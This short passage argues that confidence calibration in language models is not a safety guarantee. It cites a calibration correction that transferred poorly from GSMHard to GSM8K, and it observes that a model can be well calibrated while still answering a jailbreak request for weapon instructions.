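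Calibration can fail even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression to fit a correction to Llama-3.1-8B's confidence on GSMHard, then applied it to GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems. The correction raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K by 0.189. Both datasets contain ordinary maths problems, so a correction fitted to normal use offers little assurance about prompts written to mislead the model.

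Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model resists jailbreaks. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon, with confidence that matches its accuracy, is perfectly calibrated on that request, even though it should have refused.
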